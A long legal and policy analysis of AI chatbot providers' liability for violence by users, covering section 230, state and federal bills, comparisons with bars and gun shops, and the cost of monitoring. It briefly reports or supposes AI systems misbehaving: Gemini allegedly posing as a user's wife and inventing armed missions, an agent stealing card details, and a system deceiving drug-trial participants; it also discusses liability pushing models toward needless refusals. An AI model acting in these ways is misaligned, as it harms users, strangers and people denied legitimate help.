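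It is much less clear who supplies the information in a chatbot's reply. The statute defines a content provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Joshi, who expects OpenAI to raise the defence, says that ChatGPT reasons and carries on conversations instead of passively storing other people's material, and that OpenAI helped develop its output.

An AI provider could reply that its model learns from other people's text and responds to the user's prompt, so it is an elaborate search engine. Courts have generally protected search engines when they display extracts from other people's pages. The argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. It is weak when the chatbot writes a new sentence, and very weak for the messages Gavalas's father describes, which presented Gemini as his son's wife, because no person wrote them.

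In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a website loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, and it used the answers to match them with housing. A model that composes a dangerous answer seems to contribute more than a site that supplies a questionnaire. The statute's two main drafters have said that it does not cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

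A company that claims free speech in its own right must argue that the chatbot's words are its own expression, which conflicts with arguing under section 230 that someone else supplied them. It could avoid the contradiction by relying on users' right to receive information, as Conway allowed Character Technologies to do. Character Technologies did not rely on section 230 when it asked her to dismiss Garcia's suit.

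Section 230 may not cover a failure to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a modelling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find and rape women. She argued that the site should have warned her about the men, not that it should have removed anything users had posted, so her claim did not treat it as a publisher. A plaintiff who says that OpenAI should have contacted the police could make the same argument, but would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn.

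The same court weakened the defence in August 2026, when it held in a social media case that section 230 protects a company from liability but not from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, includes Masnick's objection that the statute was valuable mainly because it got bad cases dismissed before they became expensive to defend.

The ruling applies in the federal courts of California, where Gavalas's father and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have sued. If a judge there rejects a section 230 defence at the start of a case, the company will probably have to exchange evidence before it can appeal. In *Gavalas*, that evidence could show what Google's "sensitive query" flags meant and whether any employee saw them.

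## Bills and laws on AI liability

Appeals over section 230 and the First Amendment could take years, and legislators can change the law in the meantime, as they did for bars in Texas. Since 2025, members of Congress and state legislators have proposed shielding AI companies from lawsuits, making them easier to sue, and requiring them to publish safety plans. Several states now require safety plans, but none of the proposals described here to shield companies from lawsuits has become law.

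### Proposals to shield AI companies

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the narrowest liability shield in June 2025. Under the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a developer would be "immune from civil liability for errors" that its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. This immunity works as a safe harbour because the developer must publish two documents to qualify. A model card describes how the developer trained and tested the product and what its limits are. A model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer must also tell professionals about known failures.

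Nobody would check these documents in advance, so their quality would matter only once someone sued. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. Its knowledge would matter in one respect. After discovering a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update its documents, and if it missed the deadline and this led to harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm.

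Sen. Cynthia Lummis said that her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She was right, at least about violent users. A man planning a shooting is not a professional serving a client, so his victims could sue as before. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracker lists no cosponsors and no later action (*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, 2025).

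Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would apply to far worse harm. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, with support from OpenAI. Critics considered it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

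A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under SB 3444's threshold, a provider could owe less when more people die. Suppose a provider carelessly helps a user make a nerve agent that kills 99 people and injures no one else. At $5 million per death, it could owe $495 million. If the agent kills 100 people, the provider could owe nothing. One defence of such a rule is that damages on that scale could bankrupt a company, so raising them further would not make it more careful. Congress limited the liability of nuclear power operators in 1957 partly for that reason. But nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a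 pool that pays victims, whereas SB 3444 provides no money for victims.

The bill's safety conditions are also weak. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor its model for critical harm after release, but the developer has to show only that it followed the protocol "prior to the release". It could stop monitoring the day after release and still meet this condition. No official has to approve the protocol. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer that chose the federal option would have to certify the agreement to the state attorney general.

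The bill never got out of committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), its deadlines were extended repeatedly before it returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026.

The broadest proposal came from the White House, whose *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended in March that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Developers would not have to take any precautions to receive this protection. Unlike the 2005 gun-industry Act, which allows suits for negligent entrustment, the recommendation includes no exception for a developer that knew its user was dangerous.

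The same document would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, which include negligence law. "Penalize" might also cover only fines, not damages. Alston & Bird, a law firm, found it unclear what the sentence would override. The sentence is only a recommendation for now, but if Congress copied it into a statute, courts would have to decide what it meant, as they did with the word "applicable" in the gun Act.

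### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a fourth liability shield at length but dropped it. As it stood in March 2025, SB 813 would have had the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given the developer an "affirmative defense" to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct, so a reckless developer could still have used the defense.

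The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the most detailed criticism. In one example, a company puts certified software into self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and her family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee also thought that companies would avoid investigating certified products, because anything they found might help to prove intent. Certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to attract them. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

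Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could update safety standards as the technology developed, and legal protection would give companies a reason to follow them. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, wanted strong standards without "endless red tape" for developers.

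The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, gave the best reply. They argued that if a certifier's standards are good, a company can already tell the court that it followed them, so a shield makes a difference mainly when the standards are poor, and then injured people bear the losses. But they overlook the value of certainty. A jury might find a company careless even though it followed excellent standards, and a company that fears this has less reason to pay for certification. However, certainty also weakens the incentive to do more than the standards require, as it does under the Texas training defence for bars.

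Business groups opposed the bill too, although it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying organisations. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies were trying to follow them.

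In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption of due care", which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. This would have given a certified developer little protection in a negligence case, because the plaintiff has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

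Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to how the Consumer Attorneys described existing law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating expert auditors. A company may pay its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

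The text refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to the auditor's findings. A company might try to tell jurors about the audit but not its results. Plaintiffs would object, especially if the auditor had warned that nobody was reading the company's flags.

The law does not require any company to be audited, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the system voluntary. OpenAI supported the final bill. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it because it would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

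Some critics of AI lawsuits want Congress to act instead. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that judges without technical expertise could unintentionally shape AI development, and that small companies could not afford to follow dozens of different state laws. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer. That warning also applies to the RISE Act and SB 3444, since a company would earn protection under either largely by publishing documents.

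### Measures that make companies easier to sue

Rhode Island's S0358 would create strict liability, except for harm that a user intended. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make developers of very large models liable to injured non-users "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". This liability would apply only when the model did something that would be a crime, negligence or another civil wrong if a person did it, and the user neither intended nor could have anticipated that conduct.

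Suppose a user asks an AI system to book a holiday, and the system steals a stranger's card details to pay for it. The stranger could sue the developer under the Rhode Island bill. If a user instead asks for help with a shooting, the victims could not sue the developer under the bill. The sponsors explained in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) that the law already holds a harmful user liable, whereas an accident caused by AI may leave victims with nobody to sue. A harmful user is liable in principle, but a claim against a dead 18-year-old like Jesse Van Rootselaar is unlikely to recover much money.

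Gabriel Weil, a law professer who supported the bill, argued that existing law does not always hold developers of "powerful but poorly controlled AI systems" accountable. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how another company uses it. The objection is fair for a developer that provides its model to other businesses, but much weaker for one that runs the chatbot itself, because its systems process every message.

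A Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study on March 18, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Representative Lauren Carson introduced a successor in February 2026, and the House referred it to its judiciary committee. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would also cover smaller developers and injured users, but it would still exclude harm the user intended.

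The new bill also contains a defence that could make existing lawsuits harder to win. A developer would have an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law" if its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. In a suit over a shooting, the parties would first argue about which human to compare the chatbot with, since a therapist must sometimes act on a threat and a librarian usually need not. The defence also depends only on the model's conduct. If a chatbot gave careful answers but the company's staff ignored twenty flags, the company might escape liability for the staff's inaction, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

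A federal bill by Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, would help plaintiffs more directly. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* covers liability for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. AI companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights under the Act, and states could keep stronger protections. The senators argue that AI companies often put getting a product to market ahead of safety.

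The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would undercut OpenAI's argument in Florida that ChatGPT is not one. It would cover any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. A plaintiff would still have to prove causation. The sponsors' summary refers to harm to a "Business or Consumer" and does not specify whether a stranger whom a user shoots could sue. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's introduction on September 29, 2025. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

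California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. Where California law applies, Google could not escape liability in a case like *Gavalas* by arguing that Gemini had invented the armed missions on its own. The law would matter less after a shooting, because the provider usually blames the human user, and AB 316 still allows that argument. It also does not create a duty to refuse service to anyone.

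Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue for damages. The judiciary committee had warned that the original version of SB 813 would block such a suit if the chatbot was certified. SB 243 mainly protects users, though, and does not require companies to warn strangers about them.

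### Safety plans as evidence of care

Three states have passed laws that regulate the largest developers without giving victims a right to sue:

| Law | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and implement a safety framework; report critical incidents | Attorney general | No, though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
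| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Attorney general, with the state's emergency agency | No |

Leaving out private lawsuits was partly a political choice. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) emphasises incident reports, whistleblower protection and civil penalties on its page about the law. New York also reduced its maximum fine for a first violation, from $10 million in the draft that AI Frontiers described to $1 million in the final law.

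A victim might still use these laws in an ordinary negligence suit. In California, a company that broke SB 53 might face the same presumption of negligence as the bar in *Vesely*, but only for the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The families in Tumbler Ridge would have trouble showing that a school shooting is that kind of harm.

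The safety framework may be more useful to plaintiffs. A company that has published a promise to review dangerous accounts will struggle to argue that reviewing them was impractical. SB 53 also requires a company to implement its framework, so breaking that promise could violate the law. But a framework written for biological weapons and cyberattacks may contain nothing about a lonely user who asks about guns.

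A company that followed its plan could offer that as evidence of care. Under section 16 of the Restatement (Third), obeying a relevant statute is evidence that a defendant was careful but does not prove it. Florida's highest court took the same position in the K-Mart case. SB 813, as enacted, treats audits in much the same way.

A company's lawyers have a reason to keep its AI safety plan vague, because a specific promise can count against the company. K-Mart wanted jurors told to disregard any violation of its internal policy. That instruction suits an AI safety plan less well, because the law requires the company to publish the plan so that outsiders can judge the company by it.

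Illinois's audits may help plaintiffs because someone outside the company conducts them. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the annual third-party audits as the first of their kind. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, compared the law to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. If an auditor tells a company that its staff are not following its plan, the company can no longer say it did not know. Plaintiffs would still have to obtain the auditor's report and show that the failure it described led to their injury.

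### A provider that ignored its flags

In an invented example, a large company called Larkspur develops and runs a chatbot. Its safety plan promises that an employee will read any account that its software flags three times for violence. The company later cuts its review team to save money. Over two months, the software flags one user's account twenty times, and nobody reads it. The user then shoots three people dead at his former workplace, and their families sue Larkspur for negligence. Suppose that each measure applied to the case:

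| Measure | Would it protect Larkspur? |
|---|---|
| RISE Act (not law) | No. The user was not a professional serving a client. |
| SB 3444 (not law) | No. Three deaths are too few, and he used a rifle. |
| SB 813 as introduced (replaced) | Yes, if the chatbot was certified, unless the families proved intentional misconduct. |
| SB 813 as enacted | No. An audit would only be evidence. |
| White House recommendation (not law) | Perhaps, if "penalize" covers damages. |
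| Rhode Island's 2025 bill (not law) | No, but it would not help the families either, because the user intended the harm. |
| Rhode Island's 2026 bill (not law) | Perhaps, if the chatbot's own replies met a human standard of care. |
| AI LEAD Act (not law) | No. It might give the families a product liability claim. |
| AB 316 | No. Larkspur could still blame the user. |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No. The broken promise might be evidence against it. |

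Under the laws now in force, Larkspur's plan would therefore not protect it from the suit. The families would still have to persuade a court that Larkspur owed them a duty, because none of these laws creates one.

SB 3444 would matter if the user had made a nerve agent with the chatbot's help and killed 150 people. If Larkspur, which published its plan, also followed it until the chatbot's release, it would be protected unless it had been reckless. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known or obvious danger when a precaution would be a small burden compared with the danger. Larkspur could say that none of its employees knew about this user. The families could answer that when its executives cut the review team, they knew that flags would go unread. The families could also use the safety plan to show that the executives understood the danger.

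## How an AI provider compares with a bar, a pharmacy and a gun shop

The families suing Larkspur would need a judge to recognise a new duty, so their lawyers would probably start with businesses that already have one. The rules for those businesses differ a good deal from one another:

| | Bar | Pharmacy | Gun shop | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers refusal | Visible drunkenness in most states; a customer under age | A red flag that questions do not clear up | A threat, drunkenness, a relative's warning or signs of a straw purchase | No settled legal trigger; each company applies its own rules |
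| Knowledge required | From none (Illinois) to what was apparent to the seller (Texas) | Knowledge, including wilful blindness, under the federal rule | Knew or had reason to know; in some states, should have known | Undecided |
| Who can sue | Usually the injured stranger; in some states the drinker | The government; in some states the customer; seldom a stranger | The victim, where negligent entrustment covers sales | Users' families and strangers are suing; the duty to strangers is undecided |
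| Safe harbour or immunity | Training defence in Texas; near-immunity in California | Protection for good-faith refusals in Indiana | Federal immunity with six exceptions | Free speech and section 230, both disputed |
| Known side effects | Costly insurance that careful bars also pay for | Patients in pain turned away | Fear that shops will refuse honest first-time buyers | Likely to include needless refusals and more surveillance |

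Much of the last column is undecided, so a judge or legislator could borrow from any of the other columns. The best model depends on what an AI provider can see, how it can respond, and how many harmless people that response would inconvenience.

### Words without a face

A bartender can recognize a drunk customer by his swaying and slurred speech, which few sober people show. An AI provider has to work out what a user intends, and a murderer, a crime writer and a worried parent may all type the same question. The provider has a far better record than a bar because it can keep every message in order for months, but that record contains only words.

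The pharmacist's position is closer to an AI provider's, because she also judges people partly by documents that may be false. But she can phone the doctor and look the customer up in a database. A provider can ask a user why he wants to know something, but it usually can't check his answer.

A chatbot also has far more lawful uses than a pistol or a bottle of whisky. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, describes a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. The lessons made the theft possible, but hardly anyone would think the provider should be liable for it. Under a rule as strict as Illinois's dram shop law, though, a chatbot provider would be liable for any harm people did with the skills it taught them.

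In a comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, even the Restatement (Third), whose default rule favours plaintiffs, calls it "troublesome" to let juries hear every claim that a shop should have screened its customers better. It says judges should first consider the effects on ordinary commerce, and notes that courts have not required car dealers to check whether buyers have valid driving licences. This objection is strongest against a duty to investigate every user, and much weaker once a user has said what he means to do.

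### Hosted and downloadable models

An AI provider that runs a model on its own computers supplies it one answer at a time, so it can refuse the next request, close the account, or quickly change the model for everyone. In this respect, it is more like someone who lends a friend a car and can demand it back than like a bartender or gun dealer, who can't take back a drink or a pistol after selling it.

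A company can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine, where the company cannot see the questions or stop the answers. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that no safeguard in such a model does much to prevent misuse.

A duty to refuse dangerous users makes little sense for a company that has already given its model away. Many courts would therefore say the company has no duty, as they do when someone sells a car instead of lending it. That reasoning would be more harmful here than with cars, because a company could avoid the duty by choosing a form of release that leaves it with no control.

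The law already gives developers some incentive to publish a model's weights instead of hosting it. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which downloaded model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service can keep logs. But under a negligence rule, at least, a jury could find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

Publishing a model's weights is useful because it lets outside researchers examine the model and gives a few large companies less power over who may use it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, supports openness where people can manage the risks, but warns that it can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

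Scholars disagree about whether these benefits should excuse a developer from liability. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such exemptions to the old rule that charities could not be sued, which courts have largely abandoned. Choi's comparison is persuasive because a stranger's injuries are no less serious when the model that contributed to them was free.

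The developer of a downloadable model has to take care before releasing it, though. A court could ask whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities and whether it could have withheld them. A business that downloads the model and runs it for customers can see and refuse its users, so it should owe whatever duty a hosted provider owes.

### Scale, privacy and the next chatbot

A bartender misjudges one customer at a time, but an AI provider's settings apply to all its users at once, so even a tiny error rate affects a great many people. Scale also makes precautions cheap per account, because a provider can spread the cost of a good detection system over hundreds of millions of accounts, while a corner bar has far fewer customers to cover a second bartender's wages.

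Privacy is a stronger objection to some responses than to others. When software refuses a request automatically, no one has to learn what the user asked. If an employee reviews the account, a stranger sees questions the user may never have asked a friend or a doctor. If the provider reports the user to the police, it shares those questions with people who can arrest him.

A refused user can also try another chatbot within a minute, or download a model that nobody monitors. If courts always accepted the availability of alternatives as a defence, every provider could excuse itself by pointing to the others. The argument is strong for information that is easy to find, such as a student union's opening hours, but weak for help with designing a pathogen if only a few closely guarded models can give it.

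### Checking the customer

AI companies have begun to check customers who use their models for risky cybersecurity work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a scheme for people who use its models to find security flaws, work that can help someone repair a system or attack it. Users could verify their identity, businesses could apply on behalf of whole teams, and some researchers could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

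In April OpenAI added tiers of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that users who passed stricter checks got more powerful tools, and those in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive work. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview. It considered the model too dangerous to release widely and gave access to only about 40 organisations. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a newer specialised model.

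These schemes differ from a gun shop's background check in that someone who fails can still use an ordinary chatbot. The shop checks for a reason to refuse the customer, whereas OpenAI checks for a reason to give him more than the public gets. Anthropic took another middle course when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A less capable model answered on certain sensitive topics, so the user got a weaker reply rather than none.

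An identity check, like a background check, doesn't show what a person will do next. But a company that knows a user's identity can keep him from returning after a ban, and someone who has shown his passport may hesitate to ask for help with a crime.

The method suits abilities that few people need and that could do great damage if misused. It would do little about the questions Phoenix Ikner allegedly asked before the Florida State University shooting. Anyone might ask about guns or a campus, and a provider that required a passport for every such question would collect the names of millions of people who were only curious.

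### Negligence or strict liability

Lawmakers who created a duty for AI providers would also have to decide whether a careful provider should ever be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan defends a negligence rule, under which a careful provider would not be liable. He argues mainly that a general-purpose model brings large benefits to people other than its developer. If the developer must pay for every misuse but earns only a small share of the benefit, he argues, it will train the model to "clam up far more often than is desirable".

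One of his examples is a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. To use invented figures, suppose the provider earns one cent from each answer, and the answer is worth a dollar to the average person who asks. One person in 50 million uses it to poison someone, causing a $5 million loss, so the expected harm is ten cents per answer. People are better off if the chatbot answers, but a strictly liable provider would earn one cent and expect to pay ten, so it would refuse. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as answering was reasonable.

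John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, answers this kind of objection by saying that liability doesn't forbid a company to sell anything. He argues that some customers will misuse any popular product, carelessly or on purpose, and that the designer is usually the only one who can do much to reduce misuse across all customers. He concludes that the company should pay for the harm and raise its prices. His best example is workers' compensation. Once employers had to pay for factory injuries regardless of who was at fault, they fitted guards to their machines and accidents fell.

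The example is less convincing for deliberate violence. A machine guard works because the worker doesn't want to lose a finger, but a murderer will look for a way round the safeguard. Raising prices also works badly when most of the benefit goes to people who pay little or nothing for the chatbot. In the invented example, the provider would have to charge everyone ten cents more per answer to cover the harm done by one poisoner.

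Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that governments can reward socially useful AI with grants, tax credits and prizes, so they need not do it by excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause. He adds that strict liability is easier to apply because a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

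Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would save money by refusing a given question. To change that, a government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which it is unlikely to do well. This seems right, and it matters especially for a duty to refuse, because complying with one involves millions of small decisions about what to answer.

Weil's best criticism of negligence is that courts applying it overlook larger decisions. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he observes that courts ask whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. He expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have released the model at all.

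Ramakrishnan thinks courts can ask the broader question. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. But a court may find it much harder to reach the same conclusion about a model that millions of people use safely every day.

The two professors' views on deliberate misuse are closer than this suggests. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design excludes harm that a user intended. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he favoured strict liability for misuse only where a release's social benefits do not justify its risks, and negligence otherwise. A court would have to weigh benefits against risks to decide which rule applied, much as it does in a negligence case.

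### Harm too large to pay for

The case for strict liability looks stronger for catastrophes. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have begun protecting developers at the same threshold of 100 deaths.

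A single shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would fall well below the threshold. But the bill would count harm "per event or over any 12-month period", so a hundred separate deaths in a year might qualify. If so, the provider of a very popular chatbot could be strictly liable for ordinary misuse.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability works poorly when the harm would bankrupt the company. In one of his examples, a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and the developer's assets are worth $5 billion, which is therefore the most it can lose. It can choose among three sets of safety measures:

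| Measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected loss to the company | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a selfish company would choose the basic measures because they have the lowest total cost to the company. This choice is very bad for everyone else, because moving from advanced to comprehensive measures costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm.

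Negligence does better, but only if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care. The company can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million. If the court would insist on the comprehensive measures, the company is better off keeping the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger options, but on his own figures the company would not adopt the comprehensive measures.

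Weil would deal with uninsurable harm by punishing near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion. Weil would add that sum as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each participant. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because he thinks they turn liability into a ban.

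The award would be 200 times the actual harm. Weil accepts that judges are reluctant to allow large multiples and that current law normally requires malice or recklessness. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of something that had never happened. His other suggestion, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous abilities, seems more practical, because the company would start paying before anyone was hurt. Insurers would still have to guess at the risk, as they did with bars in the 1980s.

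### Companies that would rather not know

Any liability rule can also discourage companies from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that an AI company that investigates a risk creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Its records may help them prove that the model caused an injury, and may expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk. The same thing happened on a small scale at Walmart, when the government used pharmacists' refusal forms in its case against the company.

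This especially worries him in the case of AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and few outsiders can find what they missed if they stop looking.

Under strict liability, a provider would gain nothing by saying it had not known its user was dangerous, so it would have one less reason to avoid finding out. But it would still have a reason not to keep logs that connect its answers to a crime. Ramakrishnan suggests legislators could add extra damages when a company fails to investigate harm or to hire independent auditors. He doubts that any liability rule is enough, and wants officials or neutral experts to check companies' safety work before harm occurs.

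For dangerous users, this is another argument for requiring providers to monitor in a specified way.

### A million false alarms

Monitoring has its own cost, which comes mainly from how rare dangerous users are. Suppose that a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence this year. These figures, and all the others in the example, are invented. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

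True flags: 1,000 × 90% = 900

False flags: 999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000

Fewer than one flagged user in 1,100 is planning violence. In the earlier pharmacy example, one flagged prescription in seven was invalid, even though the warning signs were much cruder. The rates differ because one in 50 of all prescriptions was invalid, while only one in a million chatbot users is planning violence.

Now suppose that trained employees review every flagged account and keep 80 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 720 planners and about 10,000 harmless people, so one in fifteen of the people still flagged is dangerous. At $50 per account, the reviews cost about $50 million, or five cents per user. The provider would need some 500 full-time reviewers and would still miss 280 of the 1,000 planners.

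Whether one in fifteen is enough depends on what the provider does next. Suppose that a tenth of the planners would each go on to kill one person, and that each death is a $5 million loss. Suppose also that refusing dangerous answers would prevent 1 per cent of those killings, closing the account 2 per cent, and calling the police 50 per cent. Calling the police about a planner is then worth 10% × 50% × $5 million, or $250,000. After the review, that benefit has to outweigh the harm to about fourteen innocent people, so the call is worth making if it harms each of them by less than $18,000. The same sum gives a limit for each response:

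| Response | Limit on harm to each innocent user, acting on the flag alone | Limit after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the answer | $4.50 | $360 |
| Close the account | $9 | $720 |
| Call the police | $225 | $18,000 |

A refusal often only briefly irritates a harmless user, so software can reasonably refuse some answers based on a flag alone. Losing an account used for work would usually cost the user more than $9, so the provider should review the case before closing the account and give the user a way to recover it.

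Calling the police is the hardest case. A short conversation on a doorstep may harm an innocent person by much less than the $18,000 limit, but armed officers at the home of a frightened man with a mental illness might kill him. The limit also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, and would fall to $3,600 if they upheld 5 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent. A reviewer should therefore need something more specific than general suspicion before calling, such as a named victim, a place or a date.

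### A model duty

A short statute for providers of hosted chatbots might combine these points as follows:

| Clause | Model rule | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The duty applies when a user's messages, taken together, show a serious risk that he will kill or badly injure another person. | Only an explicit threat against an identifiable victim; any request for dangerous information |
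| Knowledge | The provider must act on what its staff know and on what reasonable monitoring of its own service would have shown. | Only what an employee has read; no knowledge required |
| Response | It must refuse help that would make the violence easier, have a trained person review repeated flags, restrict or close the account if that person confirms the risk, and call the police about a credible plan against a particular person or place. | Refusal only; a report to the police for every flag |
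| Safe harbour | It is not liable if an independent auditor had tested its system and it followed that system with this user, unless its staff knew of the danger and ignored it. | An audit counts only as evidence; publishing a safety plan is enough |
| Appeal | A user who loses an account receives a reason and a decision from a second person within seven days. He cannot claim damages for a good-faith mistake. | No appeal; a right to sue |
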